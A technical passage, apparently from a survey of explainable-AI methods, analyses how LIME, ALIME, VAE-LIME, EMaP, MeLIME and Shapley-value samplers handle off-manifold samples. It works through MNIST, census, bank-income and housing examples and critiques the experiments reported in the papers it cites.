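Frye and colleagues illustrate off-manifold samples with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They keep some pixels of one digit and fill in the rest from other digits, as marginal sampling does. Each pixel is black or white, as in a real digit, so none looks wrong by itself, but the splice breaks the relations between pixels that make up a pen stroke. A seven with a crossbar is less common than a plain one but keeps those relations. A picture of a shirt is outside the training distribution even though nothing has been spliced.

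A splice's distance from the original depends on how many pixels it replaces. Frye and colleagues found that a digit classifier made informative predictions on splices only when nearly all the pixels came from the original. When the replacements fitted the kept pixels, the classifier needed far fewer original pixels.

In the census data, changing a single feature can create a contradiction. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that marginal sampling can keep a person's marital status as "never married" and draw "husband" for the relationship column. Both values are valid categories in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data. Weighting by closeness does almost nothing to exclude the altered record, because it differs from the real one in only one of 13 features and LIME's default formula would give it a weight of 0.93 out of 1.

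This combination is impossible because of what the words mean, but other constraints are harder to establish. Platzer and Krchova (2022), in *Rule-adhering synthetic data*, list four rules that the census data appear to follow. One is that every husband is male and every wife female, yet four of the 48,842 records break it. They observe that neither a person nor an algorithm can tell from the data alone whether a combination is impossible or just too rare to have appeared. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish unlikely inputs, such as a dataset's youngest defendant having its longest arrest record, from logically impossible ones, such as a person finishing high school before being born. They conclude that there is no reliable way to determine exactly where a distribution ends, and prefer to explain predictions using only records that exist.

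Generative models trained on the data also produce samples that break its constraints. Platzer and Krchova trained a model on 2,000 census records and generated 100,000 new records. On average, 1.6% of these violated the rule that anyone listed as a husband or wife must also be listed as married. Penalising violations during training halved that share, and forbidding the invalid combinations during sampling eliminated the violations.

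More recent generators vary widely in how often they produce invalid rows. *Synthesis Without Training* checked whether the diploma matched the years of education in 32,561 generated census rows. TabDiff got 0.19% of the rows wrong and REaLTabFormer 0.009%, but TabTreeFormer got 61% wrong, even though it produced exactly 16 distinct pairs of diploma and years. The paper's own method, GENSCRIPT, made no errors. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, trace such failures to training that rewards a generator for reproducing overall statistics, which it can do while producing invalid rows. Each learned sampler therefore needs to be tested against known constraints before anyone relies on it for explanations.

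### How quickly noise breaks a constraint

Suppose two features never differ by more than 0.1 in real data, and LIME adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each, starting from a point where they are equal. The difference between the two noisy values has variance $2s^2$, so the probability that a sample keeps the relation is

$$P(|x_1 - x_2| < 0.1) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{s\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1,$$

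where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $s = 1$ this is 5.6%. If the data contain three such pairs, with no feature in common, the probabilities multiply, and about 2 samples in 10,000 satisfy all three constraints. LIME's default of 5,000 samples would include about one.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One constraint | Three constraints | Ten constraints |
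|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.018% | 3 in 10 trillion |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.14% | 3 in 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 52% | 14% | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 60% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Samples drawn with narrow noise satisfy the constraints, but only because they stay so close to the input that they don't show how the model responds to larger changes. To test the model on an applicant whose income is one standard deviation higher, a sampler has to change both income columns together. Drawing more independent noise and discarding the invalid samples soon becomes impractical, as the top row shows.

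Continuous independent noise breaks an exact constraint with probability one, however small the noise is. Whether a small violation matters depends on how the model behaves just off the manifold.

### Models that agree on all real data

Training places few limits on that behaviour. Take any model $f$, any constraint $\Psi$ and any function $h$, and define

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + h(x)\,\Psi(x).$$

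On real data $\Psi(x) = 0$, so $f$ and $\tilde f$ make identical predictions. Elsewhere they can differ by any amount. The bank's model has this form, since $11x_1 - 10x_2 = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$. With $h = -500$ it would be $-499x_1 + 500x_2$, and its predictions for real applicants would stay the same. Both versions have the same error on the training data, so the choice between them depends on factors such as the type of model, its initial weights and any penalty on large coefficients.

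Frye and colleagues count the simplest alternatives. One can add any of the $d - m$ constraints to any of the model's $d$ inputs, which gives a family of equivalent models with $d(d-m)$ adjustable numbers. For a loan model with four features and two constraints, the family has eight adjustable numbers.

The same ambiguity affects explanations based on gradients, even though a plain gradient requires no perturbed samples. At a point on the manifold,

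$$\nabla \tilde f = \nabla f + h\,\nabla\Psi,$$

and $\nabla\Psi$ is perpendicular to the manifold. Real data can therefore pin down the model's slopes along the manifold but not across it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) demonstrates this with two models that agree wherever data can occur. Four gradient methods, including SmoothGrad, correctly gave one variable no importance in the first model but gave it a non-zero score in the second. The paper counts those scores as errors because it judges a model only by what it does on real data.

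### An outlier detector and two census models

Frye and colleagues tested how often off-manifold samples lead to wrong explanations, using artificial data whose causes they knew. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the hidden value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding unusual points, separated the two groups with 100% accuracy.

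A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest Shapley values to the first five features. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the noise in the readings was smallest (a standard deviation of 0.01), and two thirds failed when it was largest (0.15). Conditional sampling failed much less often at every noise level. A random ranking would pass only once in 15,504 attempts, so marginal sampling still did far better than chance.

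The errors arise because the calculation combines features from different points. Suppose it keeps a few features with value 0 and fills in the rest from a randomly chosen point. About half the time, that point has a hidden value of 1, so the spliced point mixes zeros with ones, which makes it an outlier. Frye and colleagues found that the detector classified many spliced points as outliers even when they contained none of the five anomalous features. As a result, features receive credit or blame for anomalies that the sampling created.

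The experiment tests conditional sampling under ideal conditions, because the researchers knew the true distribution and could sample from it directly. They also defined the correct answer by how the data were generated. But the detector might identify an outlier by the mismatch between features 2 and 7. Giving feature 7 some credit would then fairly describe the detector, even if it didn't fairly describe the anomaly.

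In their second experiment, they trained a neural network on the census data to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It reached 85% accuracy. They then produced a second network that was equally accurate and made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the records. Averaged over many people, the off-manifold Shapley value for sex was clearly above zero in the first network and zero in the second. The on-manifold values, for which they drew samples from a variational autoencoder, were similar for both networks.

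An auditor who relied on marginal sampling would conclude that only the first network uses sex, although the two networks treat nearly everyone in the data the same way. They can agree this closely because other columns reveal a person's sex, most obviously when the relationship is "husband" or "wife". Still, their 1.5% disagreement rate amounts to about 730 people across the whole dataset. Even when the networks predict the same income class, they can give it different probabilities, and the Shapley values divide up those probabilities. The experiment therefore closely approximates a comparison of two models that differ only off the manifold, but some of the gap between their explanations may reflect real differences in how they treat people.

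### Noise orthogonal to the manifold

In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) argue that noise should be orthogonal to the manifold, which is almost the opposite of on-manifold sampling, because noise along the manifold distorts the shape of the data more. They add that samples confined to a curve of data cannot show the direction of a decision boundary that crosses that curve.

Their theorem concerns a finite set of points in a flat subspace, such as a plane within a three-dimensional space. Each point moves by the same small distance $r$, either within the subspace or at right angles to it. The damage is half the largest change in the distance between any two points, once the old and new points are matched as well as possible. The theorem states that, for small enough $r$, every move at right angles to the subspace has a counterpart within it that does at least as much damage.

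Two points one unit apart show why. If each moves 0.1 towards the other, the distance between them falls by 0.2. If they move 0.1 in opposite directions at right angles to the line joining them, the distance rises to $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$, a change of only 0.02. The result is about the worst case. It guarantees that the subspace contains a harmful perturbation, but does not show whether typical ones are harmful.

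To study the average case, Vu and colleagues compared the clusters and loops in a dataset before and after adding noise. Noise orthogonal to the subspace preserved them better than noise within it on all three tabular and both image datasets. But their subspace is often larger than the manifold. For points on a circle, the subspace is the whole plane, so noise within it pushes points off the circle and blurs the loop. A sampler that moved points around the circle would keep them on the manifold and leave the loop intact. These experiments therefore don't show that on-manifold samples distort the data.

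The EMaP algorithm has five steps.

1. Learn a map from the data to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a standard method for drawing high-dimensional data.
2. Select some training points from each class, called pivots, and add the input to be explained.
3. Fit a flat approximation to the data around each pivot.
4. Add Gaussian noise to each pivot after removing the part that lies along that approximation.
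5. Give the samples to LIME, with weights based on distance in the UMAP map.

The pivots matter more than the theorem suggests. Around a single applicant with two equal incomes, orthogonal noise raises one column by $t$ and lowers the other by $t$, which changes the bank's prediction by $21t$. These samples determine only that the coefficients differ by 21, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is $(10.5, -10.5)$. On-manifold samples determine only the sum of the coefficients, and gave $(0.5, 0.5)$. Adding the two solutions gives the model's coefficients, $(11, -10)$. Since pivots are real applicants with different incomes, they supply the variation along the manifold that EMaP's noise lacks.

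Vu and colleagues found that EMaP's explanations were usually better than LIME's. When explaining a logistic regression with known coefficients on four sets of product reviews, EMaP identified the words with non-zero coefficients more accurately. They also tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing. EMaP's explanations had the highest fidelity by one measure and, by another, the lowest error among methods without access to the model's internals. On a third measure, EMaP performed about as well as LIME on the digits and better on the clothing. Vu and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish perturbed inputs from real ones, and EMaP's samples were harder to detect than those of LIME or SHAP. EMaP took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per explanation, about twice as long as LIME, after about four minutes of preparation for each image dataset.

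The direction of the noise probably doesn't explain these gains. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so removing two dimensions from evenly spread noise takes away about 0.3% of its squared length and leaves something nearly identical to ordinary Gaussian noise. EMaP also differs from LIME in its pivots and its distances, and the experiments don't separate their effects. The noise was also tiny, with a radius of 0.001 for text and 0.0001 for images, on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. Noise that small barely changes a picture in any direction, which alone would make the samples hard to detect. If LIME's ridge penalty stays in place, the noise may also have little influence on the coefficients. With the penalty of 0.01 from the earlier income example, noise of 0.0001 would have only a millionth of its proper effect.

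The reviews are also a limited test because the correct answer is the model's own list of coefficients, which favours methods that vary every word independently, whether or not the resulting texts are plausible. Vu and colleagues say EMaP's main weakness is that it needs an accurate low-dimensional map, which is hard to learn for complex data. They did not compare EMaP with a sampler that generates new points on the manifold, such as a variational autoencoder.

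## Autoencoders that weight samples and autoencoders that generate them

LIME can use an autoencoder to measure how close each noisy sample is to the input, which changes the samples' weights, or to generate the samples, which changes what the model receives. These two uses are easy to confuse. A method called ALIME does not use its autoencoder for sampling, but Knab and colleagues write that the method "samples from a Gaussian distribution with a trained autoencoder".

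### ALIME: noise weighted by latent distance

Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, wanted explanations that vary less between runs. An earlier method, DLIME, had achieved this by fitting the surrogate to a cluster of training data instead of random samples. Shankaranarayana and Runje objected that a model may have memorised its training examples, so its behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on new cases. They kept the random samples and changed how LIME selects and weights them:

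1. Standardise the training data, add a little Gaussian noise and train a denoising autoencoder to remove it.
2. Draw a large pool of points from a Gaussian distribution and compute the code of each one.
3. Compute the code of the input $x$ and its distance in latent space from every point in the pool.
4. Discard the points beyond a threshold.
5. Run the model on the remaining points and give each point $z$ the weight $e^{-\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z)-\mathrm{enc}(x)\rVert}$.
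6. Fit a linear surrogate by ridge regression.

The model receives the noisy points themselves. The decoder helps to train the encoder and then has no further role.

The ALIME paper's text and its printed algorithm differ in three details. The text fixes the threshold in advance, while the algorithm uses the distance of the $n$-th closest point. The text selects points from the random pool, but the algorithm selects them from the training data, which would contradict the paper's argument against DLIME. The algorithm also computes each weight from the data point instead of its distance. These look like misprints, and Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022) correct the last two in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*. They had to write their own implementation because no public code existed. Tan and colleagues describe ALIME as adding Gaussian noise to the input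 in one passage and as picking the nearest training points in another.

ALIME's sample weights also depend on the scale of the autoencoder's codes, which training does not fix. Doubling every code and halving the decoder's first-layer weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged but squares the weight ALIME gives each sample. A sample at latent distance 1 originally counts about 7 times as much as one at distance 3, and after the doubling it counts about 55 times as much. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the data equally well can therefore produce neighbourhoods of different sizes.

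Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on three medical datasets, with 699 breast cancer patients, 155 hepatitis patients and 583 liver patients. For each dataset, the model they explained was a neural network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons. They measured fidelity by $R^2$ and by the squared error for the patient whose prediction they were explaining, averaged over all test patients. For stability, they picked one test patient, ran each method ten times and computed the standard deviation of the coefficients. ALIME did better than LIME on every measure and dataset, though they reported the results only as plots.

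The test supports only limited conclusions. The stability scores use the absolute values of the coefficients, so a coefficient that alternated between 0.2 and −0.2 would count as perfectly stable. The hepatitis autoencoder was trained on only about 108 patients. ALIME also keeps the nearest points from a large pool, which makes the neighbourhood smaller, and a smooth model is closer to linear in a smaller neighbourhood. Selecting the same number of points by ordinary distance might have produced much of the improvement in fidelity without an autoencoder. Shankaranarayana and Runje didn't run that comparison, and they acknowledge that the method needs a more thorough analysis.

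Tan and colleagues included ALIME in their stability test on ImageNet photographs, and the results support part of the claim. At the default kernel width, the overlap between runs stayed near 0.4 for LIME, while ALIME reached 0.62 with 128 samples and 0.80 with 1,024. GLIME with Gaussian noise, which needs no autoencoder, reached 0.87 and 0.91 at those sample sizes. Tan and colleagues warn that samples far away in latent space can receive tiny weights, which would bring back the instability ALIME was meant to fix. They report ALIME's results at four kernel widths, but their formula for its weights contains no kernel width, so it is unclear what they varied.

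### A decision tree in place of the linear surrogate

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh kept ALIME's samples and replaced the linear surrogate with a decision tree. They tested both versions on data for the same three diseases (with a different version of the breast cancer data), the census data and film reviews. They measured fidelity as the share of explained cases for which the surrogate predicted the same class as the model. The linear surrogate did at least as well as the tree on every dataset, and its best score on the liver data was 0.95, against 0.82 for the tree. On the census data the scores were nearly equal, at 0.794 and 0.789. Both surrogates therefore disagreed with the model for about one person in five, although they should be most accurate for the case they are explaining.

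The stability results were mixed, and the measure favours trees that use many features. It compares the sets of features that appear in the tree across 20 runs, so a tree that used every feature in every run would get a perfect score. On the breast cancer data, the trees used an average of 25 of the 30 features.

People found the trees clearer. Evaluators familiar with machine learning saw explanations for 20 cases per dataset and guessed each case's label:

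| Dataset | Correct with the linear surrogate | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 37% | 62% |
| Hepatitis | 37% | 72% |
| Liver disease | 72% | 52% |
| Census income | 51% | 85% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 72% |

A reader can follow a tree's branches to a predicted class but can't get one from a list of the largest coefficients. The test therefore compares ways of presenting a surrogate and has little bearing on the autoencoder. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, point out that ordinary trees can be unstable because they choose their splits one at a time. Their method starts from an ordinary tree and retrains all its splits together as a neural network.

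### VAE-LIME: samples from the decoder

Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz (2020), in *VAE-LIME*, used an autoencoder to generate the samples. They worked on a model that predicts the temperature of the molten iron from a blast furnace. Its inputs are many measurements over time, and they are strongly correlated because they all reflect the same physical process. Changing one measurement independently describes a furnace that could not exist. VAE-LIME proceeds as follows:

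1. Train a variational autoencoder on the data that trained the model.
2. Encode the input to get its code $c$.
3. Draw new codes from a Gaussian distribution centred on $c$.
4. Decode each new code into a full set of measurements.
5. Run the model on the decoded samples.
6. Weight each sample by its closeness to $c$ in latent space and fit a linear regression from the decoded measurements to the predictions.

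The weight is one minus the Gower distance, which divides the difference in each dimension by that dimension's range and averages the results. For a sample with code $c'$ in a latent space of $m$ dimensions with ranges $R_j$,

$$w = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|c'_j - c_j|}{R_j}.$$

These weights are nearly uniform. If the ranges come from 1,000 Gaussian draws, each range is about 6.5 standard deviations, so the average weight is 0.88 regardless of the noise's standard deviation. A sample that is two standard deviations away in every dimension still gets a weight of 0.69. The size of the neighbourhood therefore depends almost entirely on the standard deviation of the noise in each latent dimension. Schockaert and colleagues leave that standard deviation and the number of samples for the user to set, and do not report the values they used.

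On 50 predictions, VAE-LIME had a lower mean squared error, a higher $R^2$ and a smaller error at the input being explained than ordinary LIME, but again the results appear only as plots. The error at the input is the best evidence, because the other two scores are calculated on each method's own samples, and VAE-LIME's may be easier to fit. Even so, a surrogate can match the prediction at one point and still have the wrong coefficients, especially when the measurements are correlated.

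Schockaert and colleagues also claim better stability, but they didn't repeat the method on the same input to measure it. They propose testing VAE-LIME on models that people can already interpret, but caution that success on such simple models might encourage premature optimism.

### One applicant, three methods

The bank's two income columns show how the methods differ. The applicant's form and payslips both list her income as 3.2 thousand dollars a month, and the model, $11x_1 - 10x_2$, gives her a score of 3.2. Suppose an autoencoder has learned to average the two columns into one code and copy that code back into both. It reconstructs without error every applicant whose columns agree.

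The table shows four noisy samples. The plain weights are $e^{-\text{distance}}$ with ordinary distance, as in Shankaranarayana and Runje's version of LIME. ALIME discards samples more than 1 away in latent space. The last two columns show what the model would receive if VAE-LIME drew the same four codes.

| Noisy sample | Model's score | Plain weight | Code | ALIME weight | Decoded sample | Model's score |
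|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 2.2) | 24.2 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 1.00 | (3.2, 3.2) | 3.2 |
| (3.6, 3.4) | 5.6 | 0.64 | 3.5 | 0.74 | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 |
| (2.0, 3.0) | −8.0 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.50 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| (5.3, 5.1) | 7.3 | 0.06 | 5.2 | Discarded | (5.2, 5.2) | 5.2 |

ALIME gives its highest weight to the most contradictory applicant. Her form and payslips differ by $2,000, but their average is the same as the real applicant's, so the latent distance is zero. The problem extends beyond this example because a denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise that breaks the relations between features, and the easiest way to do so is to leave that noise out of the code. Latent distance therefore measures movement along the data manifold and largely excludes movement away from it. A trained network may behave differently on samples far from its training data, but nothing in ALIME makes it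 give off-manifold samples less weight.

Since this model is linear, plain noise and ALIME lead to the same coefficients, $(11, -10)$, apart from slight shrinkage by the ridge penalty. VAE-LIME's samples keep the columns equal, which leads to the even split, $(0.5, 0.5)$. The results differ because only VAE-LIME uses a decoder to rebuild the samples before they reach the model.

### Details that the decoder smooths away

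The income example assumed a perfect decoder. Real decoders lose information, and the model under explanation may depend on what they lose.

For small noise, we can calculate the effect. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the decoder, with one row per feature and one column per latent dimension. Moving the code by a small step $\delta$ changes the decoded input by $J\delta$ and the prediction by $\nabla f^\top J\delta$. A surrogate with coefficients $\beta$ predicts a change of $\beta^\top J\delta$. The two agree for every step if

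$$J^\top\beta = J^\top\nabla f.$$

This gives only one equation per latent dimension. If the decoder returns nearly the same number of years in the current job for every code, the corresponding row of $J$ is close to zero and that feature's coefficient drops out of the equations. Software designed to keep coefficients small will then set it to zero even if the bank's model relies heavily on job tenure, and the explanation will wrongly indicate that the model doesn't use the feature.

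VAEs are most likely to drop features that vary little or have little connection to the others. Take a feature with variance $\lambda$ that is unrelated to the rest, and give it a latent dimension of its own. The decoder multiplies the code by $w$ and treats the remaining error as Gaussian with variance $s^2$. With the best possible encoder, training amounts to matching the feature's variance to $w^2 + s^2$, so

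$$w^2 = \max(\lambda - s^2,\ 0).$$

If the feature's variance is below $s^2$, the best decoder ignores the code and always returns the average. A loss that adds the squared error to the Kullback–Leibler term implies $s^2 = 0.5$, so the decoder still reproduces a standardised feature, but with less variation. If the programmer averages the squared error over 20 features instead of summing it, $s^2$ becomes 10. The VAE then drops every standardised feature that is unrelated to the others and keeps only patterns that account for more than half of the total variance. Nonlinear VAEs don't follow the formula exactly, but they face the same trade-off.

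Vlassopoulos and colleagues measured how often such losses change a model's decision. They trained a classifier on artificial pictures of flowers and passed test pictures through a VAE. The classifier gave the original and the reconstruction the same class in only 74% of cases. Adding a term to the training loss that penalised changes in the predicted probability made the latent space less suitable for linear surrogates, so they kept the standard loss and selected the training epoch at which the probabilities changed least. This raised agreement to 90%, and the same approach gave 91% on photographs of celebrities.

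The photographs also show how decoding can interfere with the model. The classifier's task was to recognise smiling women, but the explanations showed that it also responded to blurriness. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, as Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*. If every decoded sample is a little blurrier than the original photograph, the blur affects the classifier even when nothing else about the face has changed.

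A small decoding error can also have a large effect when the model's output changes sharply in directions in which real data never vary. If the decoder returns incomes of 3.25 and 3.15 for the applicant instead of 3.2 and 3.2, the bank's score rises from 3.2 to 4.25. Decoded samples reduce the influence of the model's off-manifold behaviour but don't eliminate it.

### Gaps in latent space and rare cases

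A VAE's loss function encourages the codes of real data to fill the latent space evenly, but it doesn't guarantee this. Averaging the encoder's distributions over all the training data gives the aggregate posterior,

$$q(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(c \mid x_i).$$

A hole is a region where the standard normal distribution $p(c)$ is high but $q(c)$ is low. The decoder is almost never trained on codes from holes, as *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out, so nothing constrains its output for them. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) cites studies in which codes from holes produced corrupted images and ungrammatical sentences. It also found that standard VAEs for text had no holes until researchers modified them to make better use of the codes.

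An autoencoder with a low training loss can still have holes in its latent space. *D2C* (2021) shows this with a distribution $q(c)$ that is twice $p(c)$ over half of the latent space's probability and zero elsewhere. The divergence between the two is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is small for a latent space with many dimensions, yet half of all codes drawn from $p(c)$ would fall into a hole.

VAE-LIME is less likely to sample from holes in the latent space than a generator that draws codes from the whole space, because it adds noise to the code of a real input. Its samples reach a hole only if the noise is wide enough or the input's code lies close to one. Unusual inputs are more likely to lie near a hole because fewer training examples surround them.

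Rare cases are also at a disadvantage because they contribute little to the average loss. Suppose one applicant in 200 is self-employed and has no payslips, so the bank records an income of 3.2 on the form and 0 on the payslips. The autoencoder that averages the columns reconstructs this applicant as $(1.6, 1.6)$. The model gives the real applicant a score of 35.2 and the reconstruction a score of 1.6. VAE-LIME would then generate samples around the reconstruction and explain the prediction for an ordinary employee with half the income. The error on this applicant would barely raise the average reconstruction error, because the autoencoder reconstructs the other 199 applicants perfectly.

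Comparing the model's outputs for the input and its reconstruction would catch this case. Vlassopoulos and colleagues applied such a check before testing their explanations, selecting only images whose class stayed the same after reconstruction. This is a sensible precaution, but their results therefore leave out the roughly 10% of images for which the VAE failed.

### Latent size and noise scale

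The number of latent dimensions determines how much detail the decoder can preserve. If there are too few, features disappear as described above. A plain autoencoder with as many latent dimensions as features can copy its input, and its decoded samples may be no more realistic than noise. Vlassopoulos and colleagues used 10 dimensions for the flowers, which they had generated from five parameters, and 100 for the faces.

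The latent size also changes the effect of the noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $m$ dimensions typically moves a code by $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that distance is 1.6 in 10 dimensions and 5 in 100, so a noise scale that suits one autoencoder may not suit another.

The same noise can produce neighbourhoods of different sizes even within one autoencoder. If a decoder computes income as $e^c$, as it might after learning from skewed data, noise of 0.1 in $c$ changes a monthly income of $3,200 by about $320 and one of $60,000 by about $6,000. The bank may well want proportional changes, but the size of the neighbourhood depends on the decoder, so a user who sees only the value 0.1 can't tell how large it is. Very small noise is also a problem, because the differences between samples may be smaller than the reconstruction error.

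### MeLIME: choosing a sampler for the data

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) has a replaceable sampler and offers four versions of it. The first picks real examples near the input and adds a little noise to them, a technique called kernel density estimation. The second does the same after compressing the data with principal component analysis. The third encodes the input with a VAE, adds uniform noise to the code and decodes the result. The fourth replaces words in a text with related ones. MeLIME doesn't weight the samples, so the sampler alone defines the neighbourhood.

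The clearest example of MeLIME needs no neural sampler. The data are points along a spiral, and the model predicts the length of the spiral from the centre to each point. At $(0, 8)$ the spiral runs almost horizontally, so moving along it changes $x_1$ far more than $x_2$, and each unit moved to the left adds about one unit of length. LIME nevertheless gave more importance to $x_2$, because its noise landed between the arms of the spiral, where the model had no training data. MeLIME with kernel density estimation correctly identified $x_1$ as the more important feature, as well as the direction of its effect. A simple sampler can therefore be enough when there are few features and plenty of data.

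Botari and colleagues used the VAE sampler to explain the classification of a handwritten five. The picture shows clean strokes that support or oppose the classification. They judged it more informative than the pictures from eight other methods, but presented no numerical comparison. The clean strokes may come partly from the VAE. When a linear surrogate has more coefficients than the samples can determine, the solution with the smallest coefficients is a weighted sum of the differences between the samples and their average. If the samples are smooth digits, that sum will look like pen strokes even if the classifier responds to scattered pixels.

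MeLIME also determines how many samples to draw, adding them in batches until the surrogate's error has settled and the average change in the coefficients falls below a tolerance. That change understates the remaining uncertainty because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. After $k$ batches, the random error in a coefficient is roughly $\sqrt{k}$ times the latest change, or ten times after 100 batches. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list the subject knowledge needed to set up MeLIME as a more practical limitation.

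### Surrogates that use attributes instead of features

Vlassopoulos and colleagues fitted a surrogate to attributes that a user chooses, such as whether a person is smiling, instead of to the decoded features. The user labels some examples, and a logistic regression learns to predict each attribute from the code. Their LIME-ATT method then draws random codes, decodes them, runs the classifier on the decoded images and fits a linear surrogate from the attributes to the predictions. With nine attributes and 100 latent dimensions, the samples usually vary enough to determine every coefficient, whereas VAE-LIME's samples often don't.

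They compared LIME-ATT with their own method, which samples near the classifier's decision boundary. LIME-ATT's surrogate reproduced only 21.7% of the variation in the classifier's predictions for the flowers and 32.7% for the faces. For the flowers, where the true rule was known, they also compared each method's coefficients with those of the nearest part of the boundary between the two classes. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.57 for LIME-ATT and 0.86 for their method.

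The VAE probably isn't the main cause. When Vlassopoulos and colleagues gave ordinary LIME the five flower parameters, without any images or VAE, the similarity rose only to 0.67. A more likely cause is that LIME-ATT draws its codes from a normal distribution fitted to the whole training set and relies on weights to make the explanation local. For the faces, if the codes follow a standard normal distribution, the formula gives about two thirds of the samples a weight within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one, so a sampler can produce realistic samples and still fail to be local.

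Attributes also depend on which examples the user labels. If all the men in the labelled photographs have short hair and all the women have long hair, the attribute "male" will partly measure hair length, and so will its coefficient in the explanation.

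## Filling in missing features for Shapley values

VAE-LIME alters every feature of an input at once. Shapley values require a more flexible sampler, because their formula compares predictions with some features kept and the others hidden. With four features, the sampler has to handle all 14 ways to keep some and hide the rest.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

Let $x_S$ be the kept features of the input $x$, and let $x'$ be a random row of data that supplies values $x'_{\bar S}$ for the hidden ones. Marginal sampling accepts any row:

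$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional sampling accepts only rows that match the input on the kept features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, x'_S = x_S\big].$$

Frye and colleagues call the marginal rule off-manifold and the conditional rule on-manifold. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) call the marginal rule interventional in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*.

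Suppose that 45% of houses are large and expensive, 45% are small and cheap, 5% are large and cheap, and 5% are small and expensive. A model flags the houses in the last two groups. If the price of a large, expensive house is hidden, marginal sampling draws a price from all houses. Half of them are cheap, so the estimated chance of a flag is 50%. Conditional sampling draws only from large houses, of which 10% are cheap, so the estimate is 10%.

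The difference arises because marginal sampling runs the model on large, cheap houses five times as often as they occur among large houses. Impossible inputs can't explain it, since every sample in this example describes a kind of house that exists.

The Shapley values happen to be the same under both rules. Size and price play identical roles in this model, so they share the difference between the prediction (0%) and the average (10%) equally, at −5 percentage points each. If the model flags only large, cheap houses, as a bargain hunter might want, the rules disagree:

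| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag, nothing known | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a flag, only size known | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a flag, only price known | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a flag, both known | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value of size | +22.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Shapley value of price | −27.5 points | −7.5 points |

Both columns of Shapley values add up to −5 points. Marginal sampling reaches that total with two large contributions that nearly cancel, because it gives a large house a 50% chance of being a bargain.

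The bank's two income columns show the same pattern. If the average income is 5 (in thousands of dollars a month) and the applicant's is 3.2, the model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives marginal Shapley values of −19.8 and +18.0, and conditional values of −0.9 each. The even split in the conditional values follows from the Shapley formula, whereas LIME's came from its ridge penalty. Whichever column comes first in an ordering also determines the other, so it is given all the credit, and each column comes first in half the orderings.

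Giving rare combinations too much weight can also distort averages over a whole dataset. Frye and colleagues built an example with two yes-or-no features, which stand for disease severity and treatment intensity, and a label that stands for death. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, but among equally sick patients treatment slightly lowers the risk. They averaged each feature's contribution to the predicted probability of the correct label, so that the averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline. Treatment's average was negative with marginal sampling, as if the model would do better without it, but positive with conditional sampling. Marginal sampling also produced a large negative average for a neural network that predicts the age of abalone, a sea snail, from its size and weight.

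Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. In its simplest form, their rule fills in features by marginal sampling but counts only the completed inputs that fall within a chosen region $Z$, such as the data manifold:

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}) \in Z\big].$$

In practice, a classifier determines which inputs belong to $Z$, and the result depends on the classifier's boundary. If $Z$ includes every kind of house that exists, the rule gives the first model the same 50% as marginal sampling. If $Z$ includes only the most common 90% of houses, the rule excludes all large, cheap ones and gives 0%.

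Taufiq and colleagues object to the conditional rule because it measures how learning that a house is large changes the price we expect, whereas they want $v(S)$ to measure the effect of setting the size. Under the conditional rule, a feature the model ignores can receive credit.

### An autoencoder with a second encoder

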